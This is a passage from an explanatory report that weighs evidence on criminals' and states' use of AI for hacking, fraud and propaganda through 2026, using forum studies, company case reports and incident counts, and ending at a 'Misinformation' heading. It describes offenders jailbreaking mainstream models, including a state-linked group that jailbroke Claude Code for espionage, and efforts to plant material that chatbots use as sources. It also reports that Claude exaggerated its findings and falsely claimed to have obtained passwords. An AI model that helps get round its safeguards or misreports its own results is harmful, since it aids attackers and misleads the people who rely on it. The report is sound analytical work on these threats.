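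Sellers also offered access to ordinary AI products. Rapid7 and ReliaQuest, another security company, both describe a trade in premium accounts, some of them stolen. These accounts give offenders a current model instead of an imitation of an old one, though its guardrails still apply. Buyers of resold access may not get the model they paid for, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, to check whether they supply the models they advertise.

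Offenders could also avoid sellers by using uncensored models from Hugging Face. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a follow-up by three of the four researchers behind *Malla*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained software to trace how models on the site derive from one another, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. Three-quarters of these were compressed copies of other models, so the number of distinct models was much smaller. In a test with 55 harmful requests, a sample of the uncensored models answered 69% without refusing, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

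Some of these models had millions of downloads, but most were probably unrelated to crime. The most downloaded model, with almost 20 million, was Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model that developers use in many kinds of products. Of 52 commercial websites built on uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

The 2025 study also covered 16,106 listings on three criminal forums, only 32 of which concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised products, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free substitute for services such as WormGPT. Researchers cannot count payments for these free substitutes or buy them from a seller to test.

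## What offenders say on underground forums

Some of the people who use these free substitutes discuss them on underground forums, websites where offenders and would-be offenders trade tools, ask for help and argue. Many of the forums are open to anyone. The posts are useful evidence because the people writing them weren't answering a researcher's questions, but a post can be a boast, an advertisement or a joke.

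Hughes and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of what these communities say about AI. They found plenty of interest and experimentation in threads up to December 2025, but few successes outside spam and low-level fraud. They later added threads up to 10 July 2026, by which time AI had become a common tool for everyday coding.

### How much the researchers read

Two 2026 press releases, the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* and the University of Strathclyde's *AI has yet to transform cybercrime*, open by saying that the study analysed 100 million posts. That is roughly the size of CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's database of forum posts and chat messages, but the researchers used only part of it. The database covers more than 15 years, most of them before ChatGPT.

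Hughes and colleagues searched the database for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Not all of these were about AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single match was enough to include a thread. Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely.

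Hughes and colleagues picked 300 of those threads at random from across the forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model running on their own computers selected the remaining 2,603 (81%) as being about vibe coding (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it) or similar uses of AI in hacking. They warn that this batch would have been "wholly misleading" by itself, because it consisted of long conversations about coding and left out far more common uses of AI. The other 600 threads are therefore a better guide to what is typical. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

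### Two imagined futures

Hughes and colleagues compared the posts with two scenarios, for the greatest and the least change they could foresee. In the first, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, one person can buy a package of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal gang. The package would still need some human maintenance, and buyers would compete with each other for the same hijacked computers and customers.

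In the second scenario, "vibercrime", AI helps with coding and basic administration, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster, though they use part of the time saved to check the AI's code. Beginners produce a glut of poor tools that they don't understand and that are full of security flaws.

Up to December 2025, the forums showed only traces of the Stand-Alone Complex or vibercrime. If the Stand-Alone Complex were near, offenders should have been trading agents that set up servers, manage botnets or launder money, or at least sharing guides to them. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of such agents and no market for them. If vibercrime had arrived, beginners should have been succeeding, but they mostly reported that the tools didn't work for them. The researchers conclude that even talk of a "vibercriminal" may exaggerate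 what had changed.

### Criminal chatbots and jailbreaks

Threads about criminal chatbots such as WormGPT mostly consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Some users were excited that the chatbots would discuss forbidden subjects, although the answers tended to be very general. Others complained that the chatbots couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these products to learn or to build working tools.

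When the developers of one product closed it, they wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues withhold the product's name and date the post to the second quarter of 2024. However, *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* (2023), a review by the security company Sophos, quotes almost the same words from the announcement of WormGPT's closure in August 2023, so the later post is probably a copy.

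The developers were complaining about press attention, so they had a reason to make their product sound harmless. But their description fits most of the similar services that Lin and colleagues bought.

Forum members increasingly tried to jailbreak mainstream models. They had some early success, but from late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only days or a week. Many thought the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker guardrails than its American rivals. Others turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change, but these models were slower, needed powerful computers and gave worse answers.

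Hughes and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that guardrails make large-scale use by beginners harder. They also point to the trade in fake nude images, where one seller charged $1 per picture in 2023, which suggests that customers couldn't easily make the images themselves.

The complaints show that guardrails slowed people down. They are weaker evidence that guardrails prevented crimes, since a frustrated beginner could still use an ordinary script. Guardrails also can't explain why people got so little out of chatbots without them.

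### Coding help for people who can already code

The positive accounts of AI coding were mostly about ordinary programming. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading and sorting emails, none of which did quite what he wanted. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Many of these stories came from people's legitimate jobs or hobbies and involved tasks that no guardrail would block.

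Members who had used AI in larger projects said that a user needs to know what to ask for and how to find the mistakes. One warned that a person who doesn't understand the code won't know which part is broken, and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. Others worried about maintaining programs they hadn't really written.

Some members used AI while developing malware or tools for hiding it, but they described the same general improvements to their coding. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, or to make malware meaningfully better or harder to detect. When one user posted a guide to disguising malware with DeepSeek, another replied that if this was the future of malware, security analysts would only need to work an hour a day.

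For most criminal purposes, forum members continued to use ready-made scripts, which they could buy, or get free once the scripts had become less effective. A beginner has little reason to prefer a chatbot's untested code to a script that others have tested.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

Hughes and colleagues found much more practical use of AI in schemes that earn very little from each attempt and so depend on volume. One is search-engine spam, in which people fill websites with cheap articles, raise the sites' Google rankings and collect advertising money. Forum members used language models to write blogs in bulk and to turn lists of local doctors into hundreds of pages of text. Others sold AI-written e-books or ran social media bots.

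These schemes still took a lot of work. Members edited the AI-generated text so that Google wouldn't downgrade it, and introduced bots slowly so that platforms wouldn't ban them. From 2024, many complained of falling income, because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, or reading Google's AI summaries without visiting the websites. Some responded by producing more pages.

A few tried to influence the chatbots by planting material that the models might use as a source. One said that his videos made up more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on a niche subject, but that this hadn't yet brought him any visitors.

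Members also used AI in some romance scams and in "eWhoring", the forums' name for selling sexual images or conversation under a false identity. They used it to talk to more people at once, make fake pictures and pass identity checks on social media. One described answering victims in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on a video call with a false face. But others said customers had become suspicious of automated replies or had left for AI companions. In one thread, someone who worked with a real woman was told to advertise that fact and charge more.

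### Skill, secrecy and jobs

Hacker communities admire technical skill, so members disagreed about whether using AI was lazy. Some said that only a person with real skills could use it well, which let them accept the technology without giving up their idea of a good hacker. Others feared losing their skills. One experienced user at first used AI for simple, repetitive code, then decided that writing it himself kept him in practice.

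Forum members also resented the use of AI on the forums, where people posted long chatbot explanations to build a reputation. In 2023, the administrator of XSS, a Russian-language forum, introduced a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 to answer members' technical questions. According to Sophos, the chatbot refused to tell one member how to write malware.

Some forum users worried about leaving evidence with an AI company. Sophos' later review, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, describes a lonely member who said he had talked to GPT-4 every day for almost two years. He agreed with another user that this was terrible for his security.

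From mid-2025, Hughes and colleagues saw growing anxiety about legitimate programming work. One freelance web developer complained that people with AI tools and made-up experience had flooded the market. The posts show only this anxiety, but the researchers suggest that lay-offs could push skilled programmers towards crime, which might matter more than any help AI gives beginners.

### What forum posts can miss

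The software that grouped threads by topic was not very reliable. When Hughes and colleagues checked it on six boards devoted to AI, where nearly every thread should have had an AI topic, it left 43.7% of the threads without any topic. It also needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it could easily miss a new technique that only a few people were discussing. The researchers' charts, in which no AI topic exceeds 100 threads a month, therefore show changes over time better than they show the total amount of discussion.

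About 80% of the threads the language model selected were relevant, but it almost always gave them the wrong label. For instance, it couldn't reliably distinguish people who had used AI to overcome a barrier from people who were just talking about AI. The researchers therefore ignored the labels and read the threads themselves. They didn't measure how many relevant threads the model had missed.

A more serious problem is that successful offenders may keep quiet to avoid attracting competitors or the police. In a 2023 discussion about earning money from AI-generated models, one forum member said that the few who succeed avoid attention, while some of those who fail become gurus.

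Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members gain status, and sellers gain customers, by demonstrating methods that work. Useful techniques therefore tend to lead to guides and paid services, as happened with AI spam. This is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of ordinary members were secretly succeeding with AI malware, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a small group was doing so and keeping its tools to itself.

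The amount of discussion is also hard to interpret. Talk of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, perhaps because the chatbots had been of little use. Talk of automated article writing also declined, but researchers think people stopped asking about it because the methods had become routine. Both explanations are plausible, so a drop in the number of threads can mean either that a technique failed or that it worked well enough to become routine.

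Finally, the study covers only open forums. It leaves out states and organised crime, and it provides little evidence about private groups on services such as Telegram. For example, Sophos notes in its second review that Chinese-language groups running romance-baiting scams were frequently using AI to produce text and images, while most members of the forums it studied remained sceptical.

### Other forum studies up to the end of 2025

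For its first review, in November 2023, Sophos looked at the Russian-language forums Exploit and XSS, which attract more professional offenders, and the English-language Breach Forums and Hackforums. Two of them had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many of the AI posts shared jailbreaks that were already public or advertised stolen ChatGPT accounts.

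Members of the more professional forums mostly discussed what AI might do one day. On Breach Forums and Hackforums, less skilled users were already trying to make malware with it, but Sophos saw nothing new or sophisticated in the results. Some of these users couldn't get past ChatGPT's restrictions or understand the errors in its code.

Sophos counted ten criminal chatbots and similar tools in 2023. A year later, it found only three new ones, and one Russian-language forum still had fewer than 150 posts about language models in 12 months, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. The main change was that a handful of offenders had added AI to their tools for spam and for researching people and companies.

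Hughes and colleagues also cite an earlier academic study of 160 forum threads by the criminologist Benoît Dupont and two others, which used data from security companies. It likewise found that offenders were mainly trying to adopt or jailbreak mainstream tools and had little success with custom-made criminal ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the threads described short-lived services, arguments over quality and fears that sellers were recording what their customers typed.

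These studies agree on the main points, but they may not be fully independent. Hughes and colleagues don't name their forums, so some could be the same ones that Sophos or Dupont's group examined.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied Dread, a discussion site on the dark web, which people can reach only with software that hides their location. They collected all 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud and hacking communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

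| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's total |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 286 | 0.17% |
| Fake identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Using the results against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but AI still came up in only three of every thousand posts and comments. Sundriyal and colleagues could calculate that share because they collected everything in these communities, not just threads containing AI terms. They probably missed some discussion because their search terms didn't include "AI" on its own.

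Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has reached the communities where people share knowledge but has barely reached those concerned with carrying out fraud. The table supports this for banks and money laundering. Those two stages had eight mentions of AI in total, but would have had about 30 at the rate in the fraud-methods communities. However, people discussing fake documents mentioned AI slightly more often than people discussing fraud methods. The clearest difference is between the hacking community, which had 62% of all mentions, and everyone else.

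The researchers also suggest that security teams could get early warning by watching the hacking community. AI first came up in the banking community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community after 27 months. Each delay depends on the date of a single post or comment, so both are poor estimates of how long the next technique would take to spread.

### Whether the tone changed in 2026

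AI became a prominent topic on the forums in 2026, according to Sophos' *AI in the underground* (2026). The company had reported in its first two reviews that it wasn't a hot topic. New channels devoted to AI kept appearing. From January, established recruiters advertised for people who could write prompts or use AI for them, much as they already hired programmers.

Hughes and colleagues saw a similar change. Their enlarged collection contained 175,290 threads, 77,395 more than the original. If all the extra threads began in the seven months after the first cut-off, the monthly rate of new threads was about four times as high as before. The second search may have picked up some older threads, so the increase could be smaller.

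Many people in those threads began using Claude for coding from January, when legitimate programmers were doing the same. They used it overwhelmingly for general programming in illegal businesses rather than for malware or break-ins. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Jailbreaks were in demand but had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' defences were fairly effective.

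Forum users also began to discuss agents, mostly for running bots and for dull administrative and maintenance work. This is closer to the Stand-Alone Complex than anything Hughes and colleagues found in 2025, but it is still far from an automated gang.

Greater use of AI didn't obviously make people richer. Members often announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Software prices were falling, and some members supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. Scammers took advantage of the demand for AI by selling fake access to Claude.

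Sophos describes more ambitious products, including voice bots for telephone fraud and a chatbot for writing malware. In March, a group with a good reputation on the forums announced a marketplace for stolen company data that would use machine learning to pick out the valuable files. Sophos didn't check whether any of these products worked. It notes that sellers also use AI as a marketing label. For example, one advertised a new version of Cobalt Strike, an established attack tool, with a connection to Claude.

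When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and said it could find and combine software flaws as well as highly skilled people, experienced forum members disagreed about whether to believe it. AISI's tests soon showed that the model could carry out serious attacks on simulated networks. The sceptics had good reason to doubt the criminal chatbots of 2023, but by spring 2026 their experience was a poor guide to what the best models could do.

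The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier period. Sophos gives examples but no counts comparable with those in its previous reviews. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads that Hughes and colleagues read for their update. In their main study, they had found this method misleading when used by itself. Sundriyal and colleagues' data end in January. None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, when the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

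## Case reports from AI companies, investigators and governments

The forum studies leave out state hackers and organised crime. The main evidence about these groups comes from case reports, in which a company or government agency describes an attack it has investigated. Case reports include the clearest examples of AI being used in real crimes, but outsiders can rarely check them because investigators usually keep their records private.

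### What each reporter can see

| Reporter | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own customers' accounts, requests and answers | Use of other companies' models or downloaded ones, and what happened to the victims |
| Incident responder | Files, commands and connections on a victim's systems | The attacker's prompts |
| Government agency | Reports from many victims | Attacks that victims missed or kept quiet about |

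An AI company has the most direct evidence of what a model did, but only on its own service, and some offenders make their activity there hard to trace. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers linked to China who tried to open accounts automatically, or used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If a hacker spreads an attack across several companies' models, each company may see only a few harmless-looking requests.

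*Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The intruder was searching subscribers' records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and planted backdoors on three more servers in 13 minutes. The hacked machines were communicating with an address that hosted the control page of CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool built for authorised security tests.

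The intruder also changed accounts, settings and routes after each failure, as an AI agent would. But Microsoft said the evidence didn't show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. A skilled person with good scripts can also move quickly, so speed alone doesn't show how much the AI did.

Many of the organisations that report cases also have something to sell. On 16 November 2026, the day Google announced its finding about fully automated attacks, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*, which promotes a Google product as a defence against them. An AI company's incentives are more mixed, because when it reports misuse it advertises its monitoring and the power of its model, but also admits that the model helped a criminal. Government agencies have a reason to emphasise threats, because they want organisations to take precautions. These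 incentives don't make the reports false, but they probably make dramatic cases more likely to reach the public than the many attempts in which AI was no help.

### Criminals

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude helped break into networks, decided which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

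This was far more serious than anything Hughes and colleagues had found on the forums by then. Anthropic could read the requests, so there is little reason to doubt that the criminal used Claude. It is less clear how much Claude helped. Extortion gangs had hit many more than 17 organisations in a single campaign before such tools existed, and this criminal might have broken into some of the same networks with ordinary software. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders couldn't ask them what had happened. A demand for $500,000 also may not have led to a loss of that size, because many victims refuse to pay.

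The first of the 2026 turning points appeared in a May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group. The group said it had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular system-administration program. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the program's maker, and may have stopped the attack before it began.

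Google's evidence came from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models are good at noticing and conventional scanners tend to miss. That makes its explanation more plausible, but human experts find such mistakes too.

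In September, Google described a criminal who had used AI agents for most of an operation. According to CyberInsider, the intrusion took place in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, who was after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran a group of agents there. ITPro reports that the attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

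The six hours may not include the time someone spent writing the prepared instructions. That would make the first campaign less impressive than it sounds, but later ones could be even quicker because the attacker can reuse the instructions. The attacker also still has to sell the stolen login details or use them to get at something valuable.

Indian authorities have linked AI-assisted attacks to thefts of money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes an advisory from CERT-In, the national agency for cyber emergencies. Attackers altered business records or approval arrangements, and the organisations' own payment systems then sent the money as usual. CERT-In had earlier said that AI agents cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian targets.

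Another Indian agency put the unauthorised payments at several crore rupees (tens of millions). These cases therefore come closer than most to showing damage, the last of the four steps. But CERT-In didn't publish a total or say who was responsible. The attackers also relied on weak checks within the organisations, which someone without AI could have exploited too, though perhaps more slowly and at fewer firms.

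### The attack Google called fully automated

The attack that Google described in November can't yet be attributed to criminals or a state. Google's analysts found a system they call exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that exploit_agent used several language models, some running on the operators' own machines, to monitor popular web software for security updates. It compared the code before and after each update to infer which flaw the update fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it automatically.

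The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the operators were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. This is much stronger evidence than a forum post or an advertisement because it includes both the tool and stolen data. However, the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from more conventional attacks. Russian comments in the code suggest that its authors spoke Russian, but they don't show whom the authors worked for.

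News reports differ on how much was automated. Otto describes an intrusion with no human involved at any stage, while Riley describes the automation of one task, turning updates into exploits. Google said that attackers had completely automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a flaw and breaking in. People still had to build the system and connect it to the models, and Google's statement doesn't cover what they did with the stolen data.

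Even on the narrower reading, this case was a change from September, when Google reported that it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used on real targets. This system may have been discovered only because its operator was careless, so similar ones could have been running earlier on better-protected servers.

Other cases from the autumn also suggest that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, within a day of their disclosure. Three days later, attackers began a campaign, tracked by the security company GreyNoise, that hit hundreds of organisations. These attackers are thought to have used language models to build their exploits. Also in the autumn, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported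 that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most were useless and probably AI-generated. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August. The count was 11 a month earlier in the year and averaged eight a month in 2025. AI could be part of the reason for the increase, but the count includes zero-days regardless of how attackers found them, and a single month may be unusual.

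### State hackers

OpenAI and Microsoft published the first major reports on state hackers' use of language models in February 2024. OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to look up public information, translate text, find errors in code and do basic programming. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave them only limited help beyond what other tools already offered, and Microsoft had seen no particularly new attack techniques.

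Google reported in January 2025 that state hackers were using Gemini to work faster, but that it had not seen them gain new abilities. Ten months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were no longer using AI only to work faster and were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations. Some of this malware could change its behaviour while running.

Malware can be used in real attacks without being effective. In May 2026, Google still described much of the work on AI-assisted disguises for malware as experimental. Its examples include two programs that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had written harmless filler code to hide the malicious part, and in one program the filler checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in effect. This may fool some security software, but hiding malicious code among filler is an old technique.

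In November 2025, Anthropic reported a much more extensive use of AI. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state jailbroke Claude Code and used it to automate 80–90% of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. Claude searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and extracted data. Anthropic said that the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases and that people stepped in at a few important decision points.

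Some security researchers objected that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders had to trust the company about the hackers' identity and the amount of automation. The figure of 80–90% is easy to misread because an agent can carry out thousands of routine steps while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether an operation succeeds, such as choosing the targets. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

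These objections weaken the claim that AI had nearly replaced the hackers, but they give little reason to doubt that it did a large share of the work. Anthropic could see the AI's work directly, but had less direct evidence of who was behind the accounts.

Three months later, Google wrote that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents. The two companies used different evidence and may have been watching different groups. A state team that relied on Claude Code would have left few traces in Gemini's records.

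By May, Google was seeing more automation. The North Korean group APT45 had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thought this would have been impractical without AI. A group with suspected links to China had used agents to look for weaknesses in a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Yet attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do.

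Google's November report described a China-linked group that was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google also saw an intruder use an open-source agent system against the American aerospace sector, but the choice of target doesn't prove that a state was involved. States and criminals can use the same free tools, so an attacker's software is less and less useful for identifying them.

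### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Judging by the size of the loss, this could be the most important AI-related cybercrime so far, but it could also be a conventional theft in which AI played a small part.

Binance says that a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and its own internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its digital wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The headline of Cabral (2026), *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, also mentions the interviews and the AI tool. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, instead attributes the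 hack to the way staff used AI to write software.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack, which exposed the risks of fake interviews and poorly secured workplace AI. If the tools were just another weakness in the victim's systems, the theft is weak evidence of what language models can do for criminals, because the attackers might have exploited any other trusted program in much the same way.

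The dispute is partly about definitions. The Binance case qualifies as "AI-enabled crime" if the term includes any attack in which an AI tool played a part, but the case for including it is much weaker if the term means an attack that succeeded because the offender had a language model. The choice of definition could greatly change an estimate of losses, because $6.3 billion would far exceed the sums in all the other cases described here.

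### Influence operations

Propagandists have also adopted AI, but their results are harder to judge because an account's records don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. A break-in, by contrast, leaves a victim with missing data or money.

In its May 2026 report, Google described people linked to Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI to produce political satire and other propaganda, including printed posters. They also used Gemini for research, translation and coding. Google hadn't found the material they made with Gemini in circulation, and said that none of these attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities". It did find other AI-assisted propaganda online. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had edited real news videos and added what was probably a cloned voice, so that real journalists seemed to be delivering its message. The campaign had already been imitating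 news organisations, so AI improved an existing method.

Google's November report described a more ambitious project. According to Riley, a commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through phones in the cloud. A separate platform targeted political opinion in Europe and the Middle East. Its prompts included instructions to add camera flaws to generated photos so they would look like ordinary smartphone pictures.

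These projects address distribution, which the survey experiments on propaganda left out. The platform was designed to run 100,000 accounts, but a social network might remove most of them, or real users might ignore them. The number of people who saw the posts would be a better measure of the operation's reach than the number of accounts, but an AI company that sees the propagandist's prompts doesn't usually have that information.

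### What the NCSC saw in the autumn

Organisations in many sectors report attacks to the NCSC, so it sees a wider range of them than a single company does. Its statement of 24 November 2026 that there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September is therefore important support for the companies' reports. Martin adds that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs mainly to widely available attack systems, which the attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

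Security specialists originally built many of these systems for authorised tests. ARTEX attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Withdrawing such a tool may achieve little once copies are circulating. ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, which it owned, in November because of the abuse, but The Hacker News reports that the operators in Microsoft's case had already replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX.

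The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, which is compatible with Google's findings. The zero-day that Google reported in May may never have reached a victim, and exploit_agent looked for flaws that software makers had already fixed. For most organisations, the danger is that an agent will find a forgotten password or outdated program that human attackers might have overlooked for years. The NCSC said good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

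Martin gives no figure for the rise, so its size is unclear. Some of it may reflect defenders recognizing more of the attacks, because the agents leave many traces and because warnings about ARTEX taught defenders what to look for. The NCSC expects that future systems may leave fewer traces. If so, reports of AI-assisted attacks could fall while the attacks continued to increase.

Cheap open models may also reduce what AI companies can report. Anthropic caught both of its major 2025 cases because the attackers used Claude.

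### Counting published reports

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* collects published reports of attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It listed 289 by 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out at least part of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

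If reports continued at the same rate, there would be about 200 in 2026, two and a half times as many as in 2025. According to the website, these figures count what people noticed and wrote up, which isn't the same as what happened.

Better detection or greater interest could produce the same growth in reports. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in both 2025 and 2026, if investigators recognised and published 8% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the number of reports would rise from 80 to 200 with no increase in attacks. Calculating a crime rate would require a consistent way of finding attacks and a known number of organisations or people who could have reported one.

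Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, runs the website. In November 2026, he wrote in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he had been building the site for a few weeks, and that he had certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. Reports from 2023 and 2024 may have been harder to find than recent ones, because he compiled those years in hindsight.

The entries also cover very different things. All five from 2023 concern faked voices or faces rather than text or code, as do at least ten of the 27 from 2024. Another five of those 27 are the state groups whose accounts OpenAI closed in February 2024, so a single announcement accounts for nearly a fifth of that year's total.

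The website grades 146 of the 289 reports as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A report counts as confirmed if an AI company, a victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that the attackers used AI and has given evidence such as recovered prompts, even if no one else has checked the claim. Only 57 reports, about a fifth, have two or more independent publishers.

Repeated coverage can also make one investigation look like several. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies Anthropic's espionage case as an incident with confirmed harm, based on news articles. The AI Incident Database uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" for the same case. Both entries trace back to Anthropic's own account.

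The share of attacks that AI helped carry out nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, which fits the reports from Google and the NCSC. This share is more informative than the total because publishing more reports of every kind wouldn't change it. But it could also have risen because journalists and security companies find autonomous attacks more interesting than hackers who ask a chatbot to fix some code.

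The number of autonomous attacks also depends on how they are defined. The website lists 25 attacks that AI "ran on its own", although Google announced its first fully automated case only the day before the count. Miessler also tracks 154 open-source systems for AI-assisted hacking. He has found reports that 26 groups of attackers used 14 of these systems in real attacks, but has linked only seven of the systems to confirmed breaches. Attackers may not have used the other 140, or may have used them without anyone identifying the software.

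## How much circulating content and crime involves AI

A count of published incidents can't show what share of emails, false stories or attacks involve AI. Estimating that share requires a defined population, such as all the emails a company's staff received in March. It also requires a consistent way to recognise AI use and some knowledge of how often that method is wrong. Most percentages in headlines lack at least one of these.

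### How a good detector gives a bad estimate

Suppose AI wrote 5% of 10,000 emails. A detector catches 90% of those 500 but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 that people wrote.

| | Written by AI | Written by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies almost 95% of the emails correctly, but 475 of its 925 flags (51%) are wrong. It flags 9.25% of the emails, nearly twice the share that AI actually wrote. False alarms make up so many of the flags because people wrote most of the emails. If AI had written half of them, only about 5% of the flags would be wrong.

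A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

This only works if the error rates hold for the emails in question. A detector tested on news articles might raise more false alarms on spam. If the real false-alarm rate were 8%, the detector would flag 12.1% of the emails, and a researcher who still assumed 5% would estimate the AI share at 8.4%.

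Surveys are also subject to detection errors, which are harder to correct there. When a company asks IT managers whether attackers used AI against them, the results depend on how well the managers can recognize AI use, and nobody knows how often they are wrong.

### Misinformation

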